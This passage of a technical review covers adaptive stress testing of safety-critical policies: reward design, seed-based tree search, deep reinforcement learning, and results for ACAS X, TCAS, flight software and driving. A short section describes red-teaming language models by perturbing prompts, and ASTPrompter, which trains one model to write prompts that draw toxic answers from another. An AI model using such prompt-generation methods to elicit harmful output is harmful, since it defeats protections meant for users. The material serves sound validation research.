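$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tau(x_1,\dots,x_T)\in F,$$

where $d$ is the disturbance model and $F$ is the set of failing trajectories. To use reinforcement learning, an engineer rewrites this as a Markov decision process. In such a process an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the old state and the action. In AST the agent is the adversary, its actions are the disturbances, and the state is that of the whole simulator, including the policy under test.

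The 2018 version by Lee and colleagues has a reward in three parts:

$$R=\begin{cases}B & \text{if the episode ends in failure,}\\ -\delta & \text{if it ends safely,}\\ \log d(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $B$ is a fixed bonus and $\delta$ is the miss distance, such as the distance between two aircraft at their closest point. The logarithm turns a product of likelihoods into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximize as a total reward. The rewards are not discounted, because discounting would reduce the penalty for improbable disturbances towards the end of an episode.

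If $L$ is the sum of the log-likelihoods along a path, a failing path has a total reward of $L+B$ and a safe one has $L-\delta$. The miss distance $\delta$ guides the adversary until it finds a failure. After that, only likelihood matters in comparing failures, because $B$ is the same for all of them.

### How large the bonus must be

The path with the highest total reward is the most likely failure only if

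$$B>\max_{\text{safe paths}}(L-\delta)-\max_{\text{failing paths}}L.$$

On the danger walk, the most likely failure is the straight climb, with $L=19\ln\tfrac13=-20.87$. The most likely safe path steps straight down to 0, with $L=\ln\tfrac23=-0.41$. If the miss distance is the number of levels between a path's highest point and 20, divided by 20, the safe path has a miss distance of 0.95 and a total reward of $-1.36$. The bonus $B$ must therefore be larger than 19.5 for the climb to earn more than the safe path. With a bonus of 10, an adversary that perfectly maximised its reward would end every encounter safely at the first step.

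The derivation that Lee and colleagues published obscures this requirement. It starts from the correct total, a sum of log-likelihoods plus the bonus or minus the miss distance. The last step replaces the sum of logarithms with a product of likelihoods and leaves the other terms unchanged. This can change the ranking of paths, because it exponentiates only one term of the total. The derivation justifies the step by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and neither property would justify it. Because the logarithm is increasing, exponentiating the whole total preserves the ranking and gives the product of likelihoods multiplied by $e^{B}$ or $e^{-\delta}$.

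With a bonus of 10 on the danger walk, the published last line gives the straight climb a value of about 10 and the step down a value of $-0.28$, so the failure ranks higher. Under the reward that the adversary actually receives, the step down ranks higher. The error matters in practice because the last line suggests that any bonus above 1 is enough to rank a failure first, since a product of probabilities is never more than 1.

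The main conclusion holds without that step. All failures receive the same bonus, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one, and a large enough bonus makes it score higher than every safe path. Lee and colleagues say that the gap between the bonus and the miss-distance penalty must be large enough. An engineer can check this after finding any failure, because the most likely failure must have an $L$ at least as high as the one found. No safe path can score higher than the sum of the highest possible log-likelihoods at each step, so a bonus larger than that sum minus the found failure's $L$ is sufficient.

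The scale of the miss distance doesn't change which failure is best, but it affects the search. On the danger walk, climbing one level higher before returning to safety lowers $L$ by 1.50. If each level counts as 1 in the miss distance, the extra climb lowers the total reward by 0.50, which discourages the adversary from approaching danger. Counting each level as 10 corrects this. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) multiplies the distance by 1,000 in one example and 10,000 in another.

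The table compares their reward with the two earlier ones.

| Version | Failure | Safe end | Every other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2015 | 0 | $-\infty$ | log-probability of the transition |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | $B$ | minus the miss distance | log-likelihood of the disturbance |
| Koren and colleagues, 2020 | 0 | a large penalty, plus an optional distance term | a term based on likelihood, plus an optional heuristic |

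The 2015 reward matches the original problem exactly, but it gives every safe path the same score, so the adversary has no guidance until it finds a failure. A program also has to replace $-\infty$ with a large finite number, since one infinite penalty would make any average that included it infinite. The fixed penalty in the 2020 version has the same effect as a bonus for failures. The optional heuristic that the 2020 version adds at each step can change which failure ranks highest, because its total may differ between failing paths.

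The sign of the likelihood term is worth checking before programming the reward from these papers. Koren and colleagues subtract a quantity they recommend making proportional to the log-probability, and the survey by Corso and colleagues lists the log-probability as a cost. Taken literally, both formulas would reward the adversary for *improbable* disturbances, although the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

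### Units and episode length

The danger walk has only two possible disturbances per step, so its likelihoods are probabilities. For continuous disturbances, $d$ is a density, whose value depends on the units. Suppose the disturbance is a Gaussian position error with a standard deviation of one metre. A step with no error has a log-density of $-0.92$ in metres and $+5.99$ in kilometres.

Changing the units can change which failure ranks as most likely, because an episode ends when the policy fails and failing paths therefore have different lengths. If all episodes had the same length, the change would add the same constant to every path's log-density and leave the ranking alone. Suppose one failure comes after 20 steps, with squared errors that add up to 60 square metres, and another comes after 40 steps, with squared errors that add up to 40 square metres. In metres, their log-densities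 are $-48$ and $-57$, so the shorter path ranks first. In kilometres, they are 90 and 220, so the longer path ranks first.

Subtracting the highest possible log-density at each step removes the dependence on units. For a Gaussian error of $z$ standard deviations, the reward becomes $-z^2/2$, which is zero when there is no error. For a car approaching a pedestrian, Koren and colleagues use a similar penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single error is its size in standard deviations. But they list the distance itself rather than half its square. One error of ten standard deviations then gets the same penalty as ten errors of one standard deviation, although under a Gaussian model it is $e^{45}$ times less likely than those ten errors together.

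Even this correction depends on the units used to measure the error. In the truck test, the spread of the sensor error is smaller at short range, so the density of a small error in metres is higher when the other vehicle is close. This difference disappears when the error is measured in standard deviations. Two engineers with the same simulator and disturbance model could therefore correctly identify different failures as "most likely" if they used different units.

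### Random seeds as actions

An adversary that chooses disturbances directly needs access to the simulator's inputs and usually to its state. The prototype of ACAS X was a compiled program whose memory was hidden. Lee and colleagues solved this problem in 2015 by letting the adversary choose random seeds, the numbers that initialise a random number generator. The simulator needs three functions, which reset it to the start of the encounter, advance it by one step using a given seed, and report whether the episode has ended. The second also returns the likelihood of the disturbance it drew and whether a failure occurred.

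With a given seed, each step is deterministic, so the list of seeds used so far identifies the hidden state. To return to an earlier state, the program resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it. Splitting can use the same method when the software cannot save its memory. The seeds also let an engineer reproduce any failure exactly.

A seed chosen uniformly at random produces a disturbance drawn from the disturbance model. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so an algorithm cannot improve a promising seed by changing it slightly. If a failure needs a disturbance that occurs once in a thousand draws, the adversary has to try about a thousand seeds at that step.

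### The tree search

Lee and colleagues choose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became widely known through computer Go. Each node of the tree is a list of seeds, and each branch adds one seed to the list. For every node $n$ and seed $u$, the program stores the number of visits, $N(n)$ and $N(n,u)$, and the average total reward that followed, $Q(n,u)$. One iteration runs as follows:

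1. Reset the simulator and start at the root, which is the empty list.
2. If the current node has fewer than $kN(n)^{\alpha}$ seeds, add a random new one and choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose the existing seed with the largest value of

$$Q(n,u)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,u)}}.$$

4. Advance the simulator with the chosen seed. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the path reaches a node that is not yet in the tree or the episode ends.
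5. Add the new node and finish the episode with random seeds.
6. Update the counts and averages along the path. If the episode has the highest total reward so far, save its complete list of seeds.

The square root in step 3 is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried, so the constant $c$ controls how much it explores. Without step 2, which is called progressive widening, the program would try a new seed on every visit and never learn whether an old one was good. In their aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues set $k=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.85$, which allows about 4 seeds at a node after 10 visits, 25 after 100 and 320 after 2,000.

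The 2015 version ran a search, fixed the best first seed, and then searched again for the next seed. The later version keeps the best complete path found during the search, because that path often comes from the random part of an episode, which the tree does not record.

Keeping the best path also compensates for the tree's use of average rewards, since the engineer wants the single best path. A node that leads to the most likely failure may have a poor average if most of its continuations end safely. A very large bonus makes this worse, because the averages then depend mainly on how many continuations fail and very little on how likely each failure is. Progressive widening converges to the best solution as the number of iterations grows, but this does not guarantee that a search of 2,000 episodes will find it.

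### Deep reinforcement learning as the optimiser

A neural network can replace the tree. The network takes the simulator's state as input and outputs a probability distribution over disturbances. The training program simulates a batch of episodes, adjusts the network so that disturbances followed by high rewards become more probable, and repeats. Koren and colleagues mention trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the network.

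Unlike a tree, a network can apply what it has learned in one state to similar states, and it can adjust a continuous disturbance gradually. The simulator must accept disturbances as input instead of seeds, because seeds have no order that a network could learn from. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than tree search with less computation. But Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can need many samples and can be complicated and fragile to train. For a closed program such as ACAS X, seeds and tree search may be the only practical option.

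Corso and colleagues consider it an advantage that reinforcement learning can handle randomness that the adversary does not control. With such randomness, the solution is no longer a single most likely path to failure. The algorithm maximises the *average* total reward, so it looks for disturbances that combine high likelihood with a high chance of failure.

Either optimiser can settle on a poor local solution. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) adapts Go-Explore to work without a miss distance. Go-Explore returns to promising states it has already reached and explores from there. The backward algorithm also improved the results of all three search methods in the paper. It starts training near the end of a known failure and gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning of the episode.

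An engineer can judge the output of some systems only at the end of an episode. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) therefore runs each episode to its end before evaluating the system, and applies a multiplicative bonus of 100 to failures. The search targets severe failures as well as likely ones, so the best path it finds may not be the most likely failure.

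### Failures that a baseline avoids

Engineers replacing an old policy want to know whether the new one fails where the old one did not. To search for such failures, Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulator side by side, one with the new policy and one with the old. Both copies receive the same seed at each step, so they draw the same disturbances while the two policies behave alike, but may draw different ones once the encounters diverge. If engineers ran AST on the new policy alone and replayed each failure on the old one, the search would take no account of how the old policy behaves.

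If the tested policy fails and the baseline doesn't, the total reward of this differential version is

$$B+\delta_2+L_1+L_2,$$

where $\delta_2$ is the baseline's miss distance and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the log-likelihoods in the two simulators. A failure of the baseline costs $B$, and a safe end for the tested policy costs its own miss distance. The tree search needs no changes, because the two simulators together still take one seed and return one reward.

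However, the most likely failure that the baseline avoids does not necessarily maximize this reward, because $\delta_2$ still counts toward the total after the search has found such a failure. If the miss distance is in feet, an extra 100 feet between the baseline's aircraft raises the reward as much as making the path $e^{100}$ times more likely. The path with the highest reward may therefore be an extremely improbable encounter in which the baseline does very well. Capping $\delta_2$ at a distance that already counts as safe would limit the problem.

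Finding a failure with this search also does not mean the new policy is worse overall, since the old one may have more failures of its own. Lee and colleagues therefore ran the comparison in both directions, using each collision avoidance system in turn as the baseline.

### Language model planners

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) applies AST to language models that make driving decisions. The model receives a text description of the surrounding traffic and chooses whether to accelerate, brake, change lanes or do nothing. The simulation stays frozen at one moment while the adversary changes the text. The adversary can remove a sensor reading, add noise, shuffle the details, drop the worked examples, or switch between cautious and aggressive instructions. These changes allow 240 prompts for each traffic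 situation.

For each prompt, the program collects five answers and computes their undesirability, either from how much they disagree or from how badly they would turn out in the simulator. The reward for each change to the prompt is the resulting increase in undesirability. The increases along a path add up to the undesirability of the final prompt, so the search looks for the worst prompt rather than the most likely failure. The reward doesn't include likelihood, although Chakraborty and colleagues note that a penalty for removing reliable sensors would be easy to add.

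Chakraborty and colleagues tested three small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 20 traffic situations each. A search of about 60 prompts per situation found more than two different answers for 43% to 47% of the prompts it visited, and a search of all 240 prompts found them for 45% or 46%. They conclude that the partial searches are efficient, but 60 prompts picked at random would have done about as well, and an engineer could simply test all 240. Tree search should matter more if the adversary also controls the traffic over many steps, which Chakraborty and colleagues leave for future work.

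ASTPrompter, a 2025 method by Hardy and colleagues, trains one language model to write prompts that make another produce toxic answers. It also aims for prompts with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. This aim corresponds to the likelihood term in adaptive stress testing.

### Repeated failures

A common objection to AST is that it finds the same failure repeatedly. This happens because the objective has a single best path. Lee and colleagues explain that after the first failure, the search spends all further effort making the path more likely. If a policy has five separate faults, AST may therefore find only one.

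Engineers can start separate searches from many initial situations, as Lee and colleagues did with 100 aircraft encounters, and group the failures by cause. They can also change the reward, as Li, Deng and Sun (2026) do in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* by adding a bonus for collisions that differ from earlier ones. Their program controls one vehicle in simulated Hong Kong traffic while the other vehicles react to it. It uses the usual selection formula in the upper part of the tree. Deeper down, or after enough visits, it subtracts the square-root term instead of adding it, which favours branches with reliably good results.

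In 2,000 runs, searches with the full reward found a collision 85% of the time, compared with 76% without the reward's terms for realistic driving. The average number of new collision trajectories per run rose from 381 to 428. This count can include many small variations of one accident, so the increase is weak evidence that the program found more kinds of failure.

### Unrealistic disturbances

Another objection is that the adversary causes failures through events that never happen in practice. The likelihood term only partly solves this problem. It ranks more likely failures above less likely ones, but a large bonus for failure places even a very improbable failure above every safe path. An engineer still has to check how likely the resulting failure is and decide whether it matters.

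That judgement depends on the disturbance model, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next. If a sensor reads one standard deviation too high for 50 steps, an independent Gaussian model makes those readings $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times less likely than readings with no error. But if the real sensor has a constant offset that varies from one trip to the next, the same readings are ordinary. AST would then rank a failure caused by them far too low and might never report it.

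Li and colleagues replace the likelihood with penalties for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and unnatural driving. Their method needs no disturbance model, and the collisions it finds look more realistic, with more hard braking and less acceleration towards other vehicles. But because the penalties are not probabilities, the method does not identify which of these collisions is the most likely.

### Searches that find nothing

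Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an unsuccessful search does not show that there are no failures. Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure at least sets an upper limit on how likely any other failure can be. This is true for each individual path if the search has found the true optimum, but it does not limit the total probability of failure, because many paths contribute to it.

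Corso and colleagues describe coverage measures that could indicate when a search has been thorough enough. One measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in the space of disturbance sequences that contains no tested sequence. They note that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions. For an aircraft encounter with 300 random commands, testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each command would take $2^{300}$ episodes, or about $10^{90}$.

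The tree search does provide a small amount of ordinary statistical evidence. Whenever it tries a new seed at the root, it finishes the episode with random seeds, so that episode is an independent draw from the disturbance model. The visit count alone determines when the search tries a new seed at the root. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, about 320 of 2,000 episodes are such draws. If none of them fails, the rule for clean runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure probability from that starting situation. Direct simulation with all 2,000 episodes would have given a bound of 0.15%.

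## Results on aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers first applied adaptive stress testing to ACAS X, the successor to the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Engineers have also run both systems through tens of millions of direct simulations, so researchers can compare the failures that a search found with failure probabilities estimated from those simulations.

### TCAS and ACAS X as policies

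Like ACAS X, TCAS issues vertical-speed advisories, which range from "do not climb" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute". The two programs have identical inputs and outputs, so an engineer can swap one for the other in a simulator.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that TCAS follows rules written by experts. It first extends both flight paths in a straight line and alerts the pilot if the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both below their thresholds. It then projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second pilot delay, and chooses the direction that leaves more vertical separation. Finally, it issues the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves a required separation, such as 400 feet. Many other rules cover uncertain tracks and later changes of advice, and it is hard to predict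 how changing one rule will affect the rest.

ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table that its designers computed in advance. They modelled an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and solved it by dynamic programming, balancing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. A policy that alerted earlier and more often could prevent more NMACs, but pilots might stop trusting it. The designers therefore accepted some remaining risk, and the FAA wanted to know which encounters it came from.

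### Standards and deployment

RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, took effect in February 2020. The agency stopped accepting applications under the previous TCAS standard in March 2022. Adoption has been slow. An undated FAA presentation that was online in May 2025 lists no certifications under the new standard. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) gives guidance for both systems. AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reported that ACAS X was not mandatory but should enter use over the next few years. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the mandated system. US rules require it on turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum take-off weight above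 15,000 kg.

Congress took up collision avoidance after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington on 29 January 2025. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026) would make the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could give alerts at lower altitudes. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's March substitute text, *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), mentions the collision in its findings. Congress.wiki (2026) dates the bill's last progress to 14 April 2026. Unmanned Airspace reports that new FAA standards, which took effect in February 2026, include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones.

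### Direct simulations with up to 75 million encounters

Lee and colleagues reproduce results that MIT Lincoln Laboratory obtained by direct simulation and presented to RTCA in 2018. The table shows the probability that an encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | $2.18\times10^{-4}$ | $1.74\times10^{-4}$ | 20% |
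| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | $4.36\times10^{-4}$ | $3.63\times10^{-4}$ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | $4.11\times10^{-2}$ | $1.87\times10^{-2}$ | 54% |

The radar-based Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model (LLCEM) also supplied the pilots' commands in the stress tests. On a separate set of encounters, ACAS X also issued about half as many alerts as TCAS (121,267 compared with 252,656).

If every encounter has equal weight, the largest set contains about 27,000 NMACs for ACAS X and the LLCEM set about 1,040, which gives relative errors of 0.6% and 3%. These sampling errors are far too small to explain the advantage of ACAS X. The choice of encounters affects the estimates much more, since the NMAC probability for ACAS X in the third set is 50 to 100 times as high as in the other two.

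These figures all apply to two aircraft that are already in an encounter, so none of them is a risk per flight. Encounters are rare, and most NMACs are not collisions. Katz and colleagues put the actual rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours.

The size of the improvement also depends on the version and the assumptions. In 2015, Lee and colleagues published results from 1.5 million LLCEM encounters in which both aircraft carried the same system. TCAS reduced the probability of an NMAC to 0.8% of its value without collision avoidance, and ACAS X reduced it to 0.28%. The probability was therefore 65% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, compared with 20% lower for the LLCEM encounters in the 2018 results.

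### Two-aircraft stress tests

Lee and colleagues stress-tested a prototype from 100 starting situations, which they drew from LLCEM using a procedure that produces realistic positions and speeds likely to lead to an NMAC. The tree search ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 seconds from each start and returned the path with the highest reward. That path contained an NMAC in 18 of the 100 cases. In the other 82, either no NMAC was reachable or the search failed to find one.

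Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. Several depended on the pilot's response delay, which was five seconds for a first advisory and three seconds for later ones. In one encounter, aircraft 1 is above aircraft 2 when ACAS X tells its pilot to climb. The two aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot responds, so aircraft 1 climbs from below towards aircraft 2. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot's next delay leaves too little time, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

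In another failure, one aircraft descends fast while the other turns at about 1.5 times the standard rate. The turn quickly shortens the time to the closest approach, and ACAS X has to infer the turn from measurements of distance, bearing and altitude. The aircraft end up almost head-on, without a reversal, and an NMAC follows after 48 seconds. Lee and colleagues consider this combination very unlikely in practice.

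Two other kinds of failure involve extreme manoeuvres. In one, a pilot accelerates hard against the advisory during the five-second delay before complying. In the other, two aircraft are about to pass safely at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerates vertically towards the other. The simulator probably makes such manoeuvres too likely, because it leaves out the traffic alerts that warn real pilots before the first advisory. The designers could make ACAS X alert earlier in these situations, but it would then also alert more often in harmless ones. To decide whether that is worthwhile, they need to know how often each situation occurs, which a search does not measure.

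### Three aircraft and conflicting messages

The three-aircraft tests started with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and flying towards its centre, which they would reach in about 40 seconds. With 1,000 episodes per start, the search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starts. Unlike LLCEM, this arrangement is not based on radar records, so the 25% cannot be related to real traffic.

The most useful finding concerned coordination. When ACAS X issues an advisory, it sends a message to other equipped aircraft so that two aircraft don't both climb or both descend. These messages settle the directions for one pair at a time. With three aircraft, A, B and C, the pairs can reach the following agreements:

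- A climbs and B descends.
- B climbs and C descends.
- C climbs and A descends.

Normally, an aircraft that receives one message to climb and another to descend stays level while the others pass above or below it. In the failures that the search found, all three aircraft had such conflicting messages. ACAS X gave them all the same vertical rate, so they kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation. In one example, the near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred after 38 seconds.

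The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the teams for both systems were working on it, but the search found it without any information about the coordination logic. This result is better evidence for the method than the sudden manoeuvres, because the cause lies in the system under test and engineers can correct it.

In another three-aircraft failure, one aircraft has a second below it and a third closing from above, so it has little room to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues doubt whether any advisory could have resolved the encounter satisfactorily.

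### ACAS X and TCAS compared by search

In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched from 2,700 LLCEM starts for encounters in which a later ACAS X prototype fails but TCAS does not. Each search ran 3,000 episodes in both simulators and returned its ten best paths. A search took three hours on one processor, or about 8,100 processor-hours for all 2,700. They also strongly penalized paths in which a pilot accelerates against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about such failures.

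The later journal article repeated the search with the two systems exchanged. The table shows the results of all four experiments.

| System under test | Baseline | Starts | Starts with an NMAC | NMAC paths returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | none | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | none | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| ACAS X, two aircraft | TCAS | 2,700 | 10 | 28 |
| TCAS, two aircraft | ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 | 39 |

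In one failure of ACAS X, two aircraft converge vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both pilots to level off, but they can't do so before the aircraft cross in altitude. ACAS X then strengthens its advisories in the original directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. In the same situation, TCAS issues no advisory and the aircraft pass safely. Lee and colleagues connect this failure to the late alerts of ACAS X, which avoid many unnecessary advisories but leave less time when vertical speeds are high.

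In one TCAS failure, two aircraft fly almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issues its first advisories just as they cross in altitude, so the pilots' responses bring them closer together again. TCAS then reverses the advisories, but the aircraft cross a second time before the pilots respond. When the pilots follow the reversal, the aircraft cross a third time and have an NMAC. ACAS X alerts slightly earlier and keeps its first advisories. Better tracking may explain the difference, because both systems must estimate the other aircraft's vertical speed from altitudes reported in steps of 25 feet.

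### Find rates and failure probabilities

An adversary chose the disturbances in the first test, so the 18% is not a failure probability. It is about a thousand times the NMAC probability of ACAS X in the LLCEM simulations. Allowing more than 2,000 attempts per start would probably raise the 18% but would not change the failure probability.

Another problem with the differential counts is that paths from the same search can be small variations of one encounter, so the 28 paths contain only about ten independent results. The other count, 39, is 39% higher, and Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that direct simulation shows a difference in the same direction. The numbers of starts, 10 and 22, are a better basis for comparison. If both searches had the same chance of success, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. The result is therefore weak evidence that TCAS has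 more of these failures, and it gives little information about how often either kind occurs.

The reported probability densities do not fill this gap. The density is $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for the altitude-crossing failure and $5.8\times10^{-7}$ for the three-aircraft coordination failure. The ratio of these densities does not show how much more likely the second failure is, because the initial states come from different models and three aircraft have more random commands than two. Densities are also hard to compare between paths with the same number of aircraft. The vertical command is not random while a pilot is following an advisory, so paths of equal length can involve different numbers of random commands.

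### Search and direct simulation with equal time

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with direct simulation on 100 two-aircraft starts. Both methods were given the same time limits, up to about 2,500 seconds of computing per start, and each returned the best path it found. The tree search found more NMACs as the time limit increased, while direct simulation found none at any limit.

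This seems surprising, because ACAS X had an NMAC in about one in 6,000 of the LLCEM encounters. At the differential tests' speed of about 1.8 seconds per simulated encounter, direct simulation would have completed about 140,000 encounters in the longest comparison. About 24 of them should have ended in an NMAC at the official probability.

There are at least two possible explanations. Lee and colleagues' simulator had perfect sensors, whereas the official evaluations include sensor noise and altimeter errors. Failures may also come mainly from a few unusually dangerous starts. The official simulations had a new start for every encounter, while this comparison used only 100 starts and may have missed the dangerous ones.

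The comparison shows that, from a fixed start, the search finds failures that direct simulation misses in the same time. But it does not show that engineers needed the search to obtain examples of ACAS X failures, since the direct simulations behind the official figures had already produced thousands. The case for adaptive stress testing is strongest when engineers are studying a specific starting situation from which failures are very rare, or when they want to know, for example, where the new system fails and the old one does not.

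### Later stress tests

Later work replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, presented in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They report that a neural network adversary performed significantly better than the earlier tree search.

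Lipkis and Agogino (2023) trained such an adversary in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. It controlled the turn rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration of simulated drones whose pilots obeyed each advisory after one second, and after training it caused a failure in 97% of cases. Like the 18%, this figure measures how often the adversary succeeds. Even a very safe policy could fail in 97% of cases against an adversary that had learned one reliable way to make it fail.

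*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied the method to a policy that was itself trained with deep reinforcement learning. Such a policy has no readable rules for an engineer to inspect, so simulation testing matters even more than it does for TCAS.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* examined a different kind of aviation software, which turns a flight plan into a detailed predicted path for the autopilot. The adversary chose up to 12 waypoints and the winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A failure occurred if the software's reported length for a turn disagreed with the length calculated from the turn's radius and angle. Each method had 5,000 runs.

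| Method | Failures | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Direct simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Direct sampling of real routes | 0 | none |

The failures from adaptive stress testing were on average about 13 times as likely under the disturbance model as those from direct simulation. The paper defines this comparison as a ratio of logarithms, but it gives a value of $4.5\times10^{-161}$ for the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution to resemble the best samples so far. That value makes sense only as a ratio of the likelihoods themselves.

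Many of the 4,394 failures had the same cause, two identical waypoints in a row, so there were fewer faults than failures. Only adaptive stress testing found a more interesting kind of failure, in which the waypoints are close together but not identical. In one example, they were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued for about three nautical miles beyond its proper end. The engineers could investigate this fault regardless of its probability.

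Only the two direct methods give an estimate or a bound. On random flight plans, whose distances and directions an expert had chosen, the program failed in five of 5,000 runs. This gives an estimated failure probability of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%. On routes drawn from the navigation database, it had no failures in 5,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.06%. The program may therefore fail less often on realistic routes, though the two ranges overlap.

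### Splitting in air traffic

*A Particle System for Safety Verification of Free Flight in Air Traffic* (Blom, Krystul and Bakker, 2006) applies multilevel splitting to a related problem, the risk of collision in free flight, where pilots rather than air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. It uses an interacting particle system, which is another name for splitting with a fixed number of particles per stage. The levels are increasingly serious conflicts, and the last one is a collision.

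Equipment failures make this harder. A broken transmitter or navigation unit may contribute much of the collision risk, but such failures are so rare that few particles, if any, contain one. Splitting on distance cannot create the missing cases, for the same reason it missed the hidden fault on the danger walk. In *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis for Large Scale Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2007), the same three researchers therefore grouped the possible equipment conditions and sampled the rare ones more often, correcting the estimate with weights. This works only for failures that the model includes.

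Jacquemart and Morio (2013), in *Conflict Probability Estimation between Aircraft with Dynamic Importance Splitting*, used splitting to estimate the probability of conflicts, in which aircraft come closer than the prescribed separation. Conflicts are more common than collisions, so the results are easier to check by direct simulation.

The official NMAC probability for ACAS X is $3.6\times10^{-4}$. Estimating it by direct simulation with a relative error of 10% takes about 276,000 encounters. AMS with an ideal score would need about 790 particles and 7,100 full or partial encounters, so splitting could reduce the number of encounters by a factor of at most about 39. At a failure probability of one in a million, the factor would be nearly 5,000.

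A real score would save less, and splitting cannot vary the starting positions and speeds of a copied encounter. If a few dangerous starts cause most of the NMACs, the particles will soon descend from only a handful of starts. The ACAS X team had a simulator fast enough to run 75 million encounters, so it had little reason to accept these complications when estimating overall safety. Splitting would be more useful for a single type of encounter in which NMACs are far rarer.

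## Results on driving policies and simulated control tasks

Researchers began to stress-test driving policies in 2018, three years after the first tests of ACAS X. Driving poses an extra problem because other road users can cause collisions that no policy could avoid, so engineers have to decide which collisions count as failures. Later researchers also used splitting and related methods to estimate failure probabilities for driving software and several simulated control tasks.

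### A car and a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and two colleagues described the first of these tests in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A simulated car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The policy is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, so the car stops, but it ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. The researchers knew this was unsafe but accepted it because they wanted to test the search rather than the car.

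At each step, the adversary chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: two accelerations and four errors in the position and velocity that the car measures. The disturbance model is a Gaussian with mean zero, so on average a pedestrian keeps walking straight and the sensors are correct. Any collision counts as a failure. If an episode ends safely, the adversary loses 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. On all other steps, it loses $\log(1+M)$ points, where $M$ is the size of the disturbance in standard deviations.

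The table compares tree search with deep reinforcement learning from three starting situations. Distances are from the middle of the car's lane.

| Starting situation | Steps, tree search (one run) | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 | Car |
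| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 | Pedestrian |

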